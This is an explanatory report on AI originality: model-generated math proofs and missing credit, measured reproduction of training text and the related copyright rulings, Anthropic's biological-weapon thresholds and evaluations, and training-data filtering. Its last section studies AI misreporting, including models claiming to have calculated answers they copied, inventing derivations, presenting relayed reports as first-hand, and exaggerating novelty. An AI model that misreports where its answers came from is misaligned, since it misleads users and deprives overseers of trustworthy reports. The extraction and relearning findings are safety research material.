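In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. Alpöge said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered the counterexample. On 1 August, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, three of them from Erdős.

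Around the same time, an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Earlier work had shown that at least 41.6% of the function's nontrivial zeros are simple and lie on a particular line. Jin and colleagues report that Claude raised this figure to 67.2%.

Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao observed that people announce successes like these but not failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. He also warned that it is often unclear how much of an announced solution was already in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.

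A model can't copy a whole proof that doesn't exist yet, but it can take every lemma from existing work, and its only original contribution may be the way it combines them. Adamczewski and Bloom make this point about their benchmark of 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. He expects most solutions to contain important new ideas, but warns that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to tell which kind of solution a model has found.

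With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to 5. One of the five was Erdős's question of how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. He had worked on it since 1931, when he was 18. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

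Astra disproved one conjecture (problem 74) in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of another (problem 126) also contained three. A model that had stored a solution would probably have produced the same one each time, so the variety suggests that it was searching for one. However, its two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe all these comparisons as superficial. The model also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so any of the arguments could have drawn on published work.

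### Missing credit

Wood complains that OpenAI's original paper on unit distances did not properly cite a history of closely related ideas. If a human author had left out the same references, she writes, colleagues would assume that the author didn't know the work and had thought of the ideas independently. It is hard to assume this about a model that is in some sense familiar with all of that work.

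Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks the model's reasoning log probably indicates that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on towers of fields. If he is right, the log is better evidence that the model depended on their work than a resemblance between the two arguments would be. Wang asks whether the three expected an AI to use their papers to obtain headline results, possibly with large financial consequences, and whether mathematicians who share their work freely mean to share it with AI companies too.

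Feng and colleagues argue that a mathematics paper's authors should always be people, even when an AI produced all the mathematics and it is fully correct. An author is accountable for correct attributions as well as the proof, and they think only a person can bear that responsibility.

Wood and Wang complain about attribution, but their complaints don't imply that anyone had already disproved the conjecture. Wood calls the unit distance argument a beautiful application of number theory. A proof can be original without properly crediting earlier work, and the reverse is also possible.

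| Case | Was the result new? | Did the AI's text credit earlier work? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Yes | Not adequately |
| Problem 652 | Apparently | Yes, with errors |
| Problem 992 | No | Yes, correctly |
| Stronger version of problem 75 | No | No |

A missing citation is also easier to repair than a lack of originality. The nine mathematicians supplied many of the missing references themselves, and the theorem was still new. For problem 75, by contrast, citing the 1982 paper would have shown that nothing in the model's result was new.

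First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are not yet published. In its second round, at least one AI system received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The project asks referees to assess novelty and the accuracy of citations as well as correctness, so they have to check that the cited works exist and contain what the AI attributes to them. In its answer to problem 1105, Aletheia correctly credited a mathematician named Yuan with part of the solution, but invented publication details for a paper that was still unpublished.

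## Reproduced text in real use and in court

Extraction tests show what a determined person can get out of a model, but not how often ordinary users receive copied text without asking for it. That frequency matters to anyone who publishes a chatbot's answer as new writing. Courts have to consider both deliberate extraction and unrequested copying, and some have also had to decide whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it.

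### Copied text in ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a tutorial, a film review or a short story. They compared the responses with 10 terabytes of web text and calculated what share of each response matched it exactly in runs of at least 50 characters (roughly eight to ten words), excluding anything the model could have copied from the prompt. The average share ranged from about 7% for Gemini to more than 15% for Claude 3 Opus. They found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older models. All these models are at least two years old, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots.

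Almost every response contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters and about 0.01% one of 1,000. Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and average overlap for encyclopedia-style prompts was more than 27%. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up Nginx, a web server program.

People also repeat common phrases, so Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing posted after the models' training. For short stories and explanations, the median human text had no 50-character match, while matches made up as much as 7.5% of the median text from one model. The median human film review had no match either, but the average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised theirs.

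The higher overlap in model output than in human writing could mean that models remember more text, or only that they write more conventionally. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked models for news articles about events before and after their knowledge cutoffs. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that memory contributes. However, the web collection ended in March 2022, so it contained no reports of the later events. A long official title or a quoted statement specific to them had little chance of matching anything, whether or not the model had memorized news text.

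OpenAI gave a far lower figure in its defence against several news publishers, including the *New York Times*. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary from a website that follows such cases, reports that OpenAI's expert checked 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one in every 830,000 conversations.

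Several choices could account for the gap between 7% to 15% and one in 830,000:

- **What is counted:** Aerni and colleagues' percentages are shares of the text, while OpenAI's figure is a number of incidents. A model could put one stock phrase in every answer and score 10% on the first measure and zero on the second.
- **Length:** a higher minimum removes most matches. But if 0.01% of 20 million responses contained a match of 1,000 characters, there would still be 2,000 of them, about 80 times as many as OpenAI reports.
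- **Reference text:** Aerni and colleagues searched a large part of the public web. A search limited to the publishers' own articles would ignore a copied software manual.
- **Sample:** Aerni and colleagues' main experiment consisted entirely of writing tasks, whereas many real conversations are short questions that leave little room for copying.

PayAuthors gives neither the minimum length OpenAI's expert used nor the texts the expert searched for, so readers can't convert one figure into the other from the summary. OpenAI also has an interest in a low number. It says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, but that is OpenAI's account of its opponents' evidence. Even 24 in 20 million would mean about 1,200 incidents in a billion conversations.

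### Memorized books

Average rates are of limited use to a court because a copyright claim concerns a particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the model, given the first half, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the second half exactly.

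By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced all 304 pages with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. Unlike matched controls, a fixed cut-off doesn't account for passages that a model could predict without having memorized them, but predictability cannot explain the reproduction of an entire novel.

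The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that Meta had also used to train its Llama models. Given the first few sentences, the model wrote a different story. Its narrator was called James Stark and nicknamed Sandman Slim, as in the book, although neither name was in the prompt. The model had learned something about the novel, but the test gave no evidence that it had memorized the wording.

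Models also differ in how much of the same book they have memorized. Llama 2 70B is as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorized less of *1984* and the Harry Potter book. The 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 produces the "careless people" passage from *The Great Gatsby* about once in three attempts, compared with once in seven for the 13-billion version.

This variation causes problems for both sides in court. Developers have described their models as containing only "statistical correlations", which is hard to reconcile with a model that can write out a novel. But authors who sue as a group usually need to show that their claims have a lot in common, and a model may have memorized one member's book and nothing from another's. Checking every book is impractical, since the 200 books are only about 0.1% of Books3 and testing them took more than a year of computing time on graphics chips.

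Commercial chatbots often have filters that block copied text, so results for downloadable models do not directly apply to them. But in January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues showed that some deployed models could output whole books, or large parts of them, nearly word for word.

### What courts have decided

Lawsuits over language models can concern the use of works for training, the model itself, or its outputs. Courts have disagreed most clearly about the model itself.

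| Case | Is the trained model a copy? | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI (Munich, November 2025) | Yes, of memorized song lyrics | Under appeal in 2026 |
| Getty Images v Stability AI (London, 2025) | No | Decided by a court of first instance |
| GEMA v Suno (Munich, July 2026) | Yes, of memorized songs | Decided by a court of first instance |
| Like Company v Google (EU Court of Justice) | Not needed for the decision, in the adviser's view | Adviser's opinion given in November 2026; judges still to rule |
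| Combined OpenAI cases (New York) | Not decided | Publishers' motion on training undecided in late October 2026 |

GEMA, a German society that collects licence fees for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court held that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of the lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs, so both storing and outputting them were reproductions. Like researchers, the court treated extracting text from a model as evidence that the text was already in it.

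The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, holding that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, the parameters do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and a single image has only a limited effect on the parameters. Both points are usually true, but they don't rule out memorization. Llama 3.1 doesn't store the Harry Potter book as a string of letters either, and a model can memorize a few texts almost completely while most of its training texts leave little trace. The two courts also considered different models and evidence, so they may have disagreed less about the technology than their conclusions suggest.

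The Munich court's second ruling made the conflict harder to explain away. GEMA sued Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, over six well-known German songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found infringement in the training, in the memorized songs within the model, in offering the model to the public, and in its outputs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which discards some detail but is still a copy. They also considered research on extracting training data. The court spent 30 pages on American law because the training had taken place in the United States. It found that Suno had bypassed download restrictions to get the songs from YouTube. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the court barred Suno from producing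 close imitations of the six songs without permission. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, adds that the company must pay damages.

A chatbot can also copy a text it never memorized, if it retrieves a web page while answering. This is the main issue in Like Company v Google, the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian websites, one of which reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's Gemini to summarize the article. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

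In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommends that the judges decline to answer the questions about training. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General en el asunto C-250/25* (2026), a press release on the opinion, gives his reasons: nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in any case training is not an "online use" of them, which is what the publishers' right covers. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Szpunar discusses training anyway but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. Rijo reports that he considers training on protected works generally lawful in the EU unless publishers opt out.

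Szpunar would find infringement if the chatbot retrieved the article by getting around a paywall or a block on automated visitors, or if its answer followed the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Facts remain free to use, but rewording alone is not a defence. The dolphin answer, much of which was invented, probably doesn't meet the test.

The difference between memory and retrieval also matters in the combined cases against OpenAI in a New York federal court. The news publishers have asked for a ruling on training alone, before any trial. OpenAI replies that they confuse training with ChatGPT's separate web-browsing feature, the feature that lets it discuss current news. OpenAI also argues that training on the articles was transformative, meaning it used them for a new purpose, which favours fair use under American law. In 2025 the court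 refused to dismiss claims that some of OpenAI's outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works, so those claims will need evidence about particular outputs.

### When a model counts as containing a work

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it memorized. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will treat a model as containing a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley has represented defendants in cases against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

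The American Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed stably enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a moment, with the help of a machine if necessary. It therefore doesn't matter that a model's parameters look nothing like a book. Read literally, however, the definition counts a work as fixed only if the author authorised the fixing, so no infringing copy could exist. Courts have ignored this problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the wording alone cannot settle whether a model's parameters count as a copy.

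To judge whether a model contains a work, Lemley and Cooper look at how much a person must put in to get the work out. A file name is enough to retrieve a stored document. Microsoft Word can display *Hamlet*, but only if someone types the play, so it makes no sense to say Word contains it. Llama 3.1 70B is much closer to the stored document for the first Harry Potter book, because a few opening words reliably produce the rest. For *Sandman Slim*, they see no copy in any meaningful legal sense.

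It is harder to say whether a model contains a work that it reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Suppose a prompt produces a copyrighted passage in one of 1,000 attempts and a different text in each of the others. Few people would claim that the model already contained the other 999 texts, so it seems odd to claim this about the copyrighted one. On this view, the model contains what it needs to produce the passage, but the copy doesn't exist until the model outputs it.

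Lemley and Cooper also give a strong reply to this argument. Each of the 999 other texts might have a probability of only one in 100 million. Another 1,000 attempts would then almost certainly repeat none of them, but would produce the copyrighted passage once more on average. The passage's probability is far too high to be a coincidence and results from training on it.

The effort needed to extract a passage also depends on the method. Sampling may produce a passage once in 1,000 attempts, while beam search may return it nearly word for word the first time. A court would have to decide which method to consider without guidance from the statute. Better extraction methods could then turn a lawful model into an infringing copy even if no one changed its parameters.

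The choice of test can change the result considerably. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than anyone could extract word for word in a realistic number of attempts. If a court required that the text be extractable with little effort, it would probably count even less, unless it also accepted near-verbatim text or allowed a better search method.

Cooper and Grimmelmann support a broader view that memorized text is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it. They point out that a user can raise the temperature until the output is practically random, which removes copied text from the output but not from the model. The US Copyright Office likewise considers anything contained in a model's parameters to be a fixed copy, although Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cites no case in support.

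Haviv and colleagues argue, by contrast, that memorization should be separate from copyright. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain, where the result depends heavily on the method of reconstruction. Lemley and Cooper answer that in brain scanning a separate system produces the picture, whereas a language model produces the memorized text itself. Their reply is sound about where the information comes from, but it doesn't establish that a copy that nobody can read should matter legally.

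Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on outputs, but they doubt that current law allows it, because courts have generally treated hidden copies as copies. If a model contains a copy, the developer may be liable even if no user sees the work, and everyone who downloads the model makes another copy. Developers who publish their models would face more liability than those who keep them private, a difference that has little to do with the harm to authors. A court could also order the model destroyed, since removing a single work is very difficult.

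A developer would still have defences. A court might treat a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to infringe, though this would extend existing law. It might also find fair use, as two California judges did in 2025 for training language models. Similar arguments could apply to memorized text that only influences how a model writes new sentences.

### Debts that these tests miss

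Copyright protects the way a work expresses something, so tests for infringement look for the wording or structure of identifiable works. A model can depend heavily on a source without reproducing either. For example, if a reporter spends months uncovering a scandal, a chatbot can restate the findings in new words and a new order. On Szpunar's account, anyone may use the facts, but the chatbot could not have given that answer without the reporter's work.

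Copyright generally does not protect borrowed ideas. The mathematicians who complained about missing credit in the disproof of the unit distance conjecture wanted citations, and copyright would not have helped them. It also would not help a novelist if a model had absorbed her plot twists and used them in unrelated stories, unless the resemblance went well beyond the general idea.

Text assembled from many sources is harder to deal with because it may be unclear who deserves credit. Aerni and colleagues found responses that consisted almost entirely of text available online, often in pieces from several pages. Each page might account for only a sentence, which would usually be too little for a copyright claim. A search would find pages containing those sentences, but the model may have learned a common sentence from hundreds of other pages. Retraining it without any one page would then probably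 not change its output.

Some of the text that models copy at length raises no problem of attribution. A reader who recognizes a page of Harry Potter knows who wrote it, though the publisher may still object to the copying. Models also memorize the standard copyright notices printed in thousands of books, and Lemley and Cooper point out that this does not infringe copyright.

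## Evaluations of dangerous knowledge

Copyright questions depend on whose words a model repeated, but help with making a weapon is equally dangerous in any wording, even if none of it is new. A model could make an attack more likely by guiding an untrained person through something that specialists have known for decades.

The right safeguard still depends on where an answer came from. If a model memorized a dangerous passage, its developer can delete the passage from the training data before training the next model, or block any output that matches it. Neither measure works if the model rebuilds the same knowledge from textbooks and papers that are individually harmless. No passage in the training data matches the answer, so n-gram and near-duplicate searches find nothing, and the developer has no obvious document to delete.

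### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, separates known weapons from novel ones. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company sets a threshold for each:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
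- **CB-2:** the model can take the place of the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To meet it, a model would have to let this team do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The resulting weapon's consequences would also have to be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

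These thresholds depend on the kind of weapon, not on how the model reached its answer. A model could meet CB-1 by reciting a source or by working out the same information from general knowledge. It could even meet CB-2 without an original idea, because much of an expert's value lies in knowing which established method suits an unfamiliar case.

Anthropic uses programs to screen conversations with models that meet CB-1 and block dangerous ones, vets users who need exemptions, and secures the models against theft. It first activated these protections in 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the company called this a precaution and cited models' growing knowledge of the subject.

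### The judgments of 2026

Throughout 2026, Anthropic treated its strongest models as meeting CB-1 and judged that none met CB-2. It became less sure of the second judgment as the models improved.

| Model | Judgment published | Does it meet CB-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | No. It could not yet help well-resourced teams produce novel weapons |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | No. It was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses |
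| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | No. It was weaker overall than Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | No, but much less clearly than for earlier models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | No, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | No |

The February judgment comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and the later ones come from system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic lists its sources of evidence as automated tests, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from a model, and trials that measure how much a model improves people's work. Anthropic ran only the automated tests on Opus 4.8 because the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview.

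One of those tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Mythos Preview 0.574, while human experts averaged 0.221. A lack of this kind of knowledge evidently no longer keeps the models below CB-2. Anthropic's case that they are below it depends mostly on their poor judgment in long, open-ended work, which is harder to score.

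Anthropic had teams spend up to 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the system card, quotes the results. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

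The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working without the model would be. The low feasibility scores are more direct evidence because they measure what the teams produced. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 very good at reviewing literature but said it often exaggerated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This weakness limits its use as a researcher and also means that a model's own opinion is a poor guide to whether its answer goes beyond published knowledge.

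Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not meet CB-2 but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed the verdict. One practical reason for the vagueness is that Anthropic can't ethically test whether a model could take a team all the way to a weapon, so it has to rely on partial tasks and harmless substitutes. Even many successes on these tasks can't fully prove that a model meets the threshold, and one missing ability is enough to argue that it doesn't.

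### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce experts |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team that lacks a leading specialist |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

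Anthropic changed the definition "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's changelog. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic says the change clarifies what it had always meant, and that its earlier arguments that a model did not meet the old definition would also show that the model does not meet the new one.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and says the change weakens the policy, though he notes that the changelog describes it as a revision. He is right that the new threshold is harder to pass in the kind of help it requires, since a model that halved the time an expert team needed would help the team significantly without replacing anyone. But it is not strictly harder, because the new definition also covers less destructive weapons than the old one did.

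Anthropic's argument supports him more than it supports calling the change a "clarification". If every model below the old threshold is also below the new one, the new threshold is at least as hard to reach. The argument does not show that every model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

In February, Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 could not help well-resourced teams produce novel weapons. In June, two weeks after the definition of CB-2 changed, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it did not meet CB-2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August risk report reached a similar conclusion about its models. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have met the old definition, because that definition also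 required damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

Models with the same CB-2 verdict can have different safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), neither Opus 5.5 nor Sonnet 5.5 meets CB-2, but Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, including limits on biology research that could serve good or harmful purposes.

A more basic objection is to the assumption that scarce expertise is the main barrier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about examining only that one. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes models as making parts of expert judgment cheap and widely available. If so, risk could rise because many people each get some of the help an expert would give, even if no model fully replaces an expert. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question how much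 protection comes from the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by doing. They warn that safety assessments that rely on this protection may give false security.

Other developers set their thresholds differently. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold for meaningful help to novices with known threats, much like CB-1. Its "Critical" threshold included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, which is closer to Anthropic's old wording than to the new one because it assumes the model is helping an expert. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework based its threshold on whether a model would give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, and did not separate novel threats from known ones.

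### Tests with no published answer

A model could score highly on questions about published biology by reciting its training data. Anthropic therefore uses two tests from the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics that use unpublished data.

In one evaluation, the model receives a small set of RNA sequences with measurements of how well each performs an unspecified function. It has to find a pattern, predict the results for other sequences, and then design new sequences that should perform better. Anthropic runs each model eight times, with two hours of computing and standard scientific software. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018, with a limit of two to three hours.

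| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, all test sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Prediction, best 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Best new design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Median new design | 6.84 | 8.98 |

The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model orders the sequences perfectly and about 0 if its order is no better than random. Opus 4.8 could separate good sequences from bad ones but could not rank the best ones. Part of the drop in its score on the best sequences is statistical, because correlations usually shrink when a test covers a narrow range. Its designs were also weaker. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, shows a similar gap between prediction and design. Anthropic reports that Haiku beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of the prediction test but struggled to turn its predictions into new sequences.

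The other test concerns the outer shell of a virus that gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Models predict which of 1,000 unpublished variants will assemble properly. Anthropic ran the test with and without reference data. Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 with none, 0.783 with published data on the same virus and 0.748 with a general protein database. Mythos Preview's scores also fell slightly, from 0.837 to 0.827 and 0.834 respectively. Evidently, the models weren't limited by a lack of reference data. But they may have learned much of the published work during training, so these results don't show that they could make the predictions without it.

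A model that does well on these tests can't have recited the answers, but it could have reconstructed them. Standard statistical methods applied to the measurements in the prompt may predict the results well, and an unpublished variant may behave much like its published relatives. To measure how far a model goes beyond that, testers would need to know how well a routine analysis scores on the same data. Anthropic treats the RNA test as an early warning and considers success on it necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences.

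Test writers can also ask about knowledge that is hard to find by searching. Experts who took the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) could use the internet and still did poorly. Such questions protect against memorized answers less well than unpublished data does, because a model may have learned an answer from text that a person would struggle to find.

### Joining scattered facts

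Deleting every document that states a dangerous fact may leave clues to it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts to test whether models can combine such clues. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on statements of the distances between known cities and a place labelled only with a number. No training document identified the place, which was Paris. The model could then name Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people commonly eat there, without having training documents in its prompt or writing out any reasoning.

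The answer can be found only by combining the distances. The distance from one city leaves a circle of possible locations, a second distance usually narrows these to two, and a third identifies the right one. A search for a single sentence from which the model learned the answer would therefore find nothing, and removing any one distance would probably make no difference.

Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in other tasks. A model trained on the results of single coin flips could report whether a coin was biased. Another, trained on separate pairs of inputs and outputs, could write down the mathematical function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to infer complicated structures. The conditions were also favourable, because the clues made up the training set and the models had already learned a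 great deal about Paris. In an ordinary corpus, the clues would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) later found a limit on models' ability to combine facts learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, they trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts, for example that one person is married to another and that the spouse was born in a certain city. When the two facts appeared in separate documents, the models did no better than chance at saying where the first person's spouse was born, unless they wrote out the intermediate step. They could answer without writing it out when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt.

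These results are compatible because the distances all provide evidence for one hidden fact, so training can strengthen the same association many times, while the marriage question requires the model to retrieve one fact and use it to look up another. The limit offers little protection, because current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer. A safety test that forbids written reasoning would underestimate what they can piece together.

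### Filtering a subject out of the corpus

Removing a whole subject from the training data tests how much a model depends on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on an ordinary corpus and others on the same corpus with material related to biological threats filtered out. They identified this material with a list of key terms and a trained classifier. The comparison resembles counterfactual memorization, but it removes many related documents at once, so redundant sources are less of a problem.

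The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When trained further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted relearning the subject much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after the initial training. A little training can restore knowledge that a model has only learned to withhold, but the filtered models had to learn it almost from the beginning.

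So at this size, the models could not rebuild the removed material from what was left. But the filter was broad, so it probably removed many harmless documents that would have helped with reconstruction. The experiment can't show what a model would infer if its developer deleted only the explicit statements and kept the surrounding science. Larger models might also recover more, as GPT-4 did from scattered clues.

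The filtered models could use relevant information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, much as Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged closed-book answers more than open-book ones. A filtered model may therefore regain much of the removed knowledge if it has a search engine or if a user pastes in a source.

Filtering should work best for facts that nobody can derive, such as the result of a particular experiment, and worst for conclusions that follow from general principles. A developer who wants to rely on filtering would need to test the filtered model with written reasoning and search turned on, since a closed-book quiz wouldn't test whether the model can recover the knowledge through either.

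## What models say about where their answers come from

If a developer asks a model whether it recalled an answer or worked it out, the model will usually give a plausible account, but that account may have little to do with how it produced the answer. Very few studies have asked models this question and checked the replies against the models' training data. Most of the evidence comes from related tests of introspection, citation and written reasoning.

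### When a false account is dishonest

A songwriter who unknowingly reuses a tune heard years ago is wrong to call it new, but isn't lying. Likewise, a model's false account of an answer's origin is dishonest only if the model had access to the true origin.

| Case | Example | Is the false account dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no access to the origin | It claims to have devised a lemma that it learned from a paper, and can't tell the lemma from its own steps | No, but the confident claim is unjustified |
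| The model has access and misreports the origin | It takes an answer from a note in the prompt and claims to have calculated it | Yes, unless it misread the note |
| The model recalls an answer and invents a derivation | It writes steps that played no part in producing the answer | Only if it could also tell that it had recalled the answer |

To test whether a model has access to information about its training, researchers could train two copies, only one of them on a given passage, and ask both whether they have seen it. If the replies don't differ, they aren't evidence of access. If access is established some other way, a false reply to a plain question is a misreport. Detecting an invented derivation requires a different test, such as removing the written steps and checking whether the answer stays the same.

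A model can also misreport a source by mistake. In the tests in *LaunderBench* (2026), models could see how a claim had passed from one person to another, yet some presented a relayed report as first-hand testimony. Four models made no such errors in the simpler tests, and success depended on capability, so the failures look more like poor reading than concealment.

### Whether models can recognise recall

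*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's self-description as introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. That dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state internally before describing it, though Lindsey tests this last condition only indirectly.

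Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model is introspecting. A model that says it has seen the Gettysburg Address is almost certainly right, but anyone could guess this from the speech's fame. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a similar case in which a model correctly identified its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. Later work found that the model was using cues in the text that any reader could use.

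Evidence about probability is more relevant, because memorization gives a text unusually high probability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. If the same is true of memorized passages, a model could give a passage very high probability without being able to report this. The overview describes the wider evidence on introspection as mixed.

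Some of the more positive evidence comes from Lindsey's experiments on Claude models. In one, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added an activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of whether it meant to write the word therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity. But a model also produces memorized sentences through its normal processing, so this ability wouldn't necessarily help it distinguish them from sentences it composed.

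In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named an artificially added concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Researchers have also trained models to describe activations, and the models describe their own better than those of other models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this advantage to architecture, because a model already processes its own activations but needs extra training to interpret another model's.

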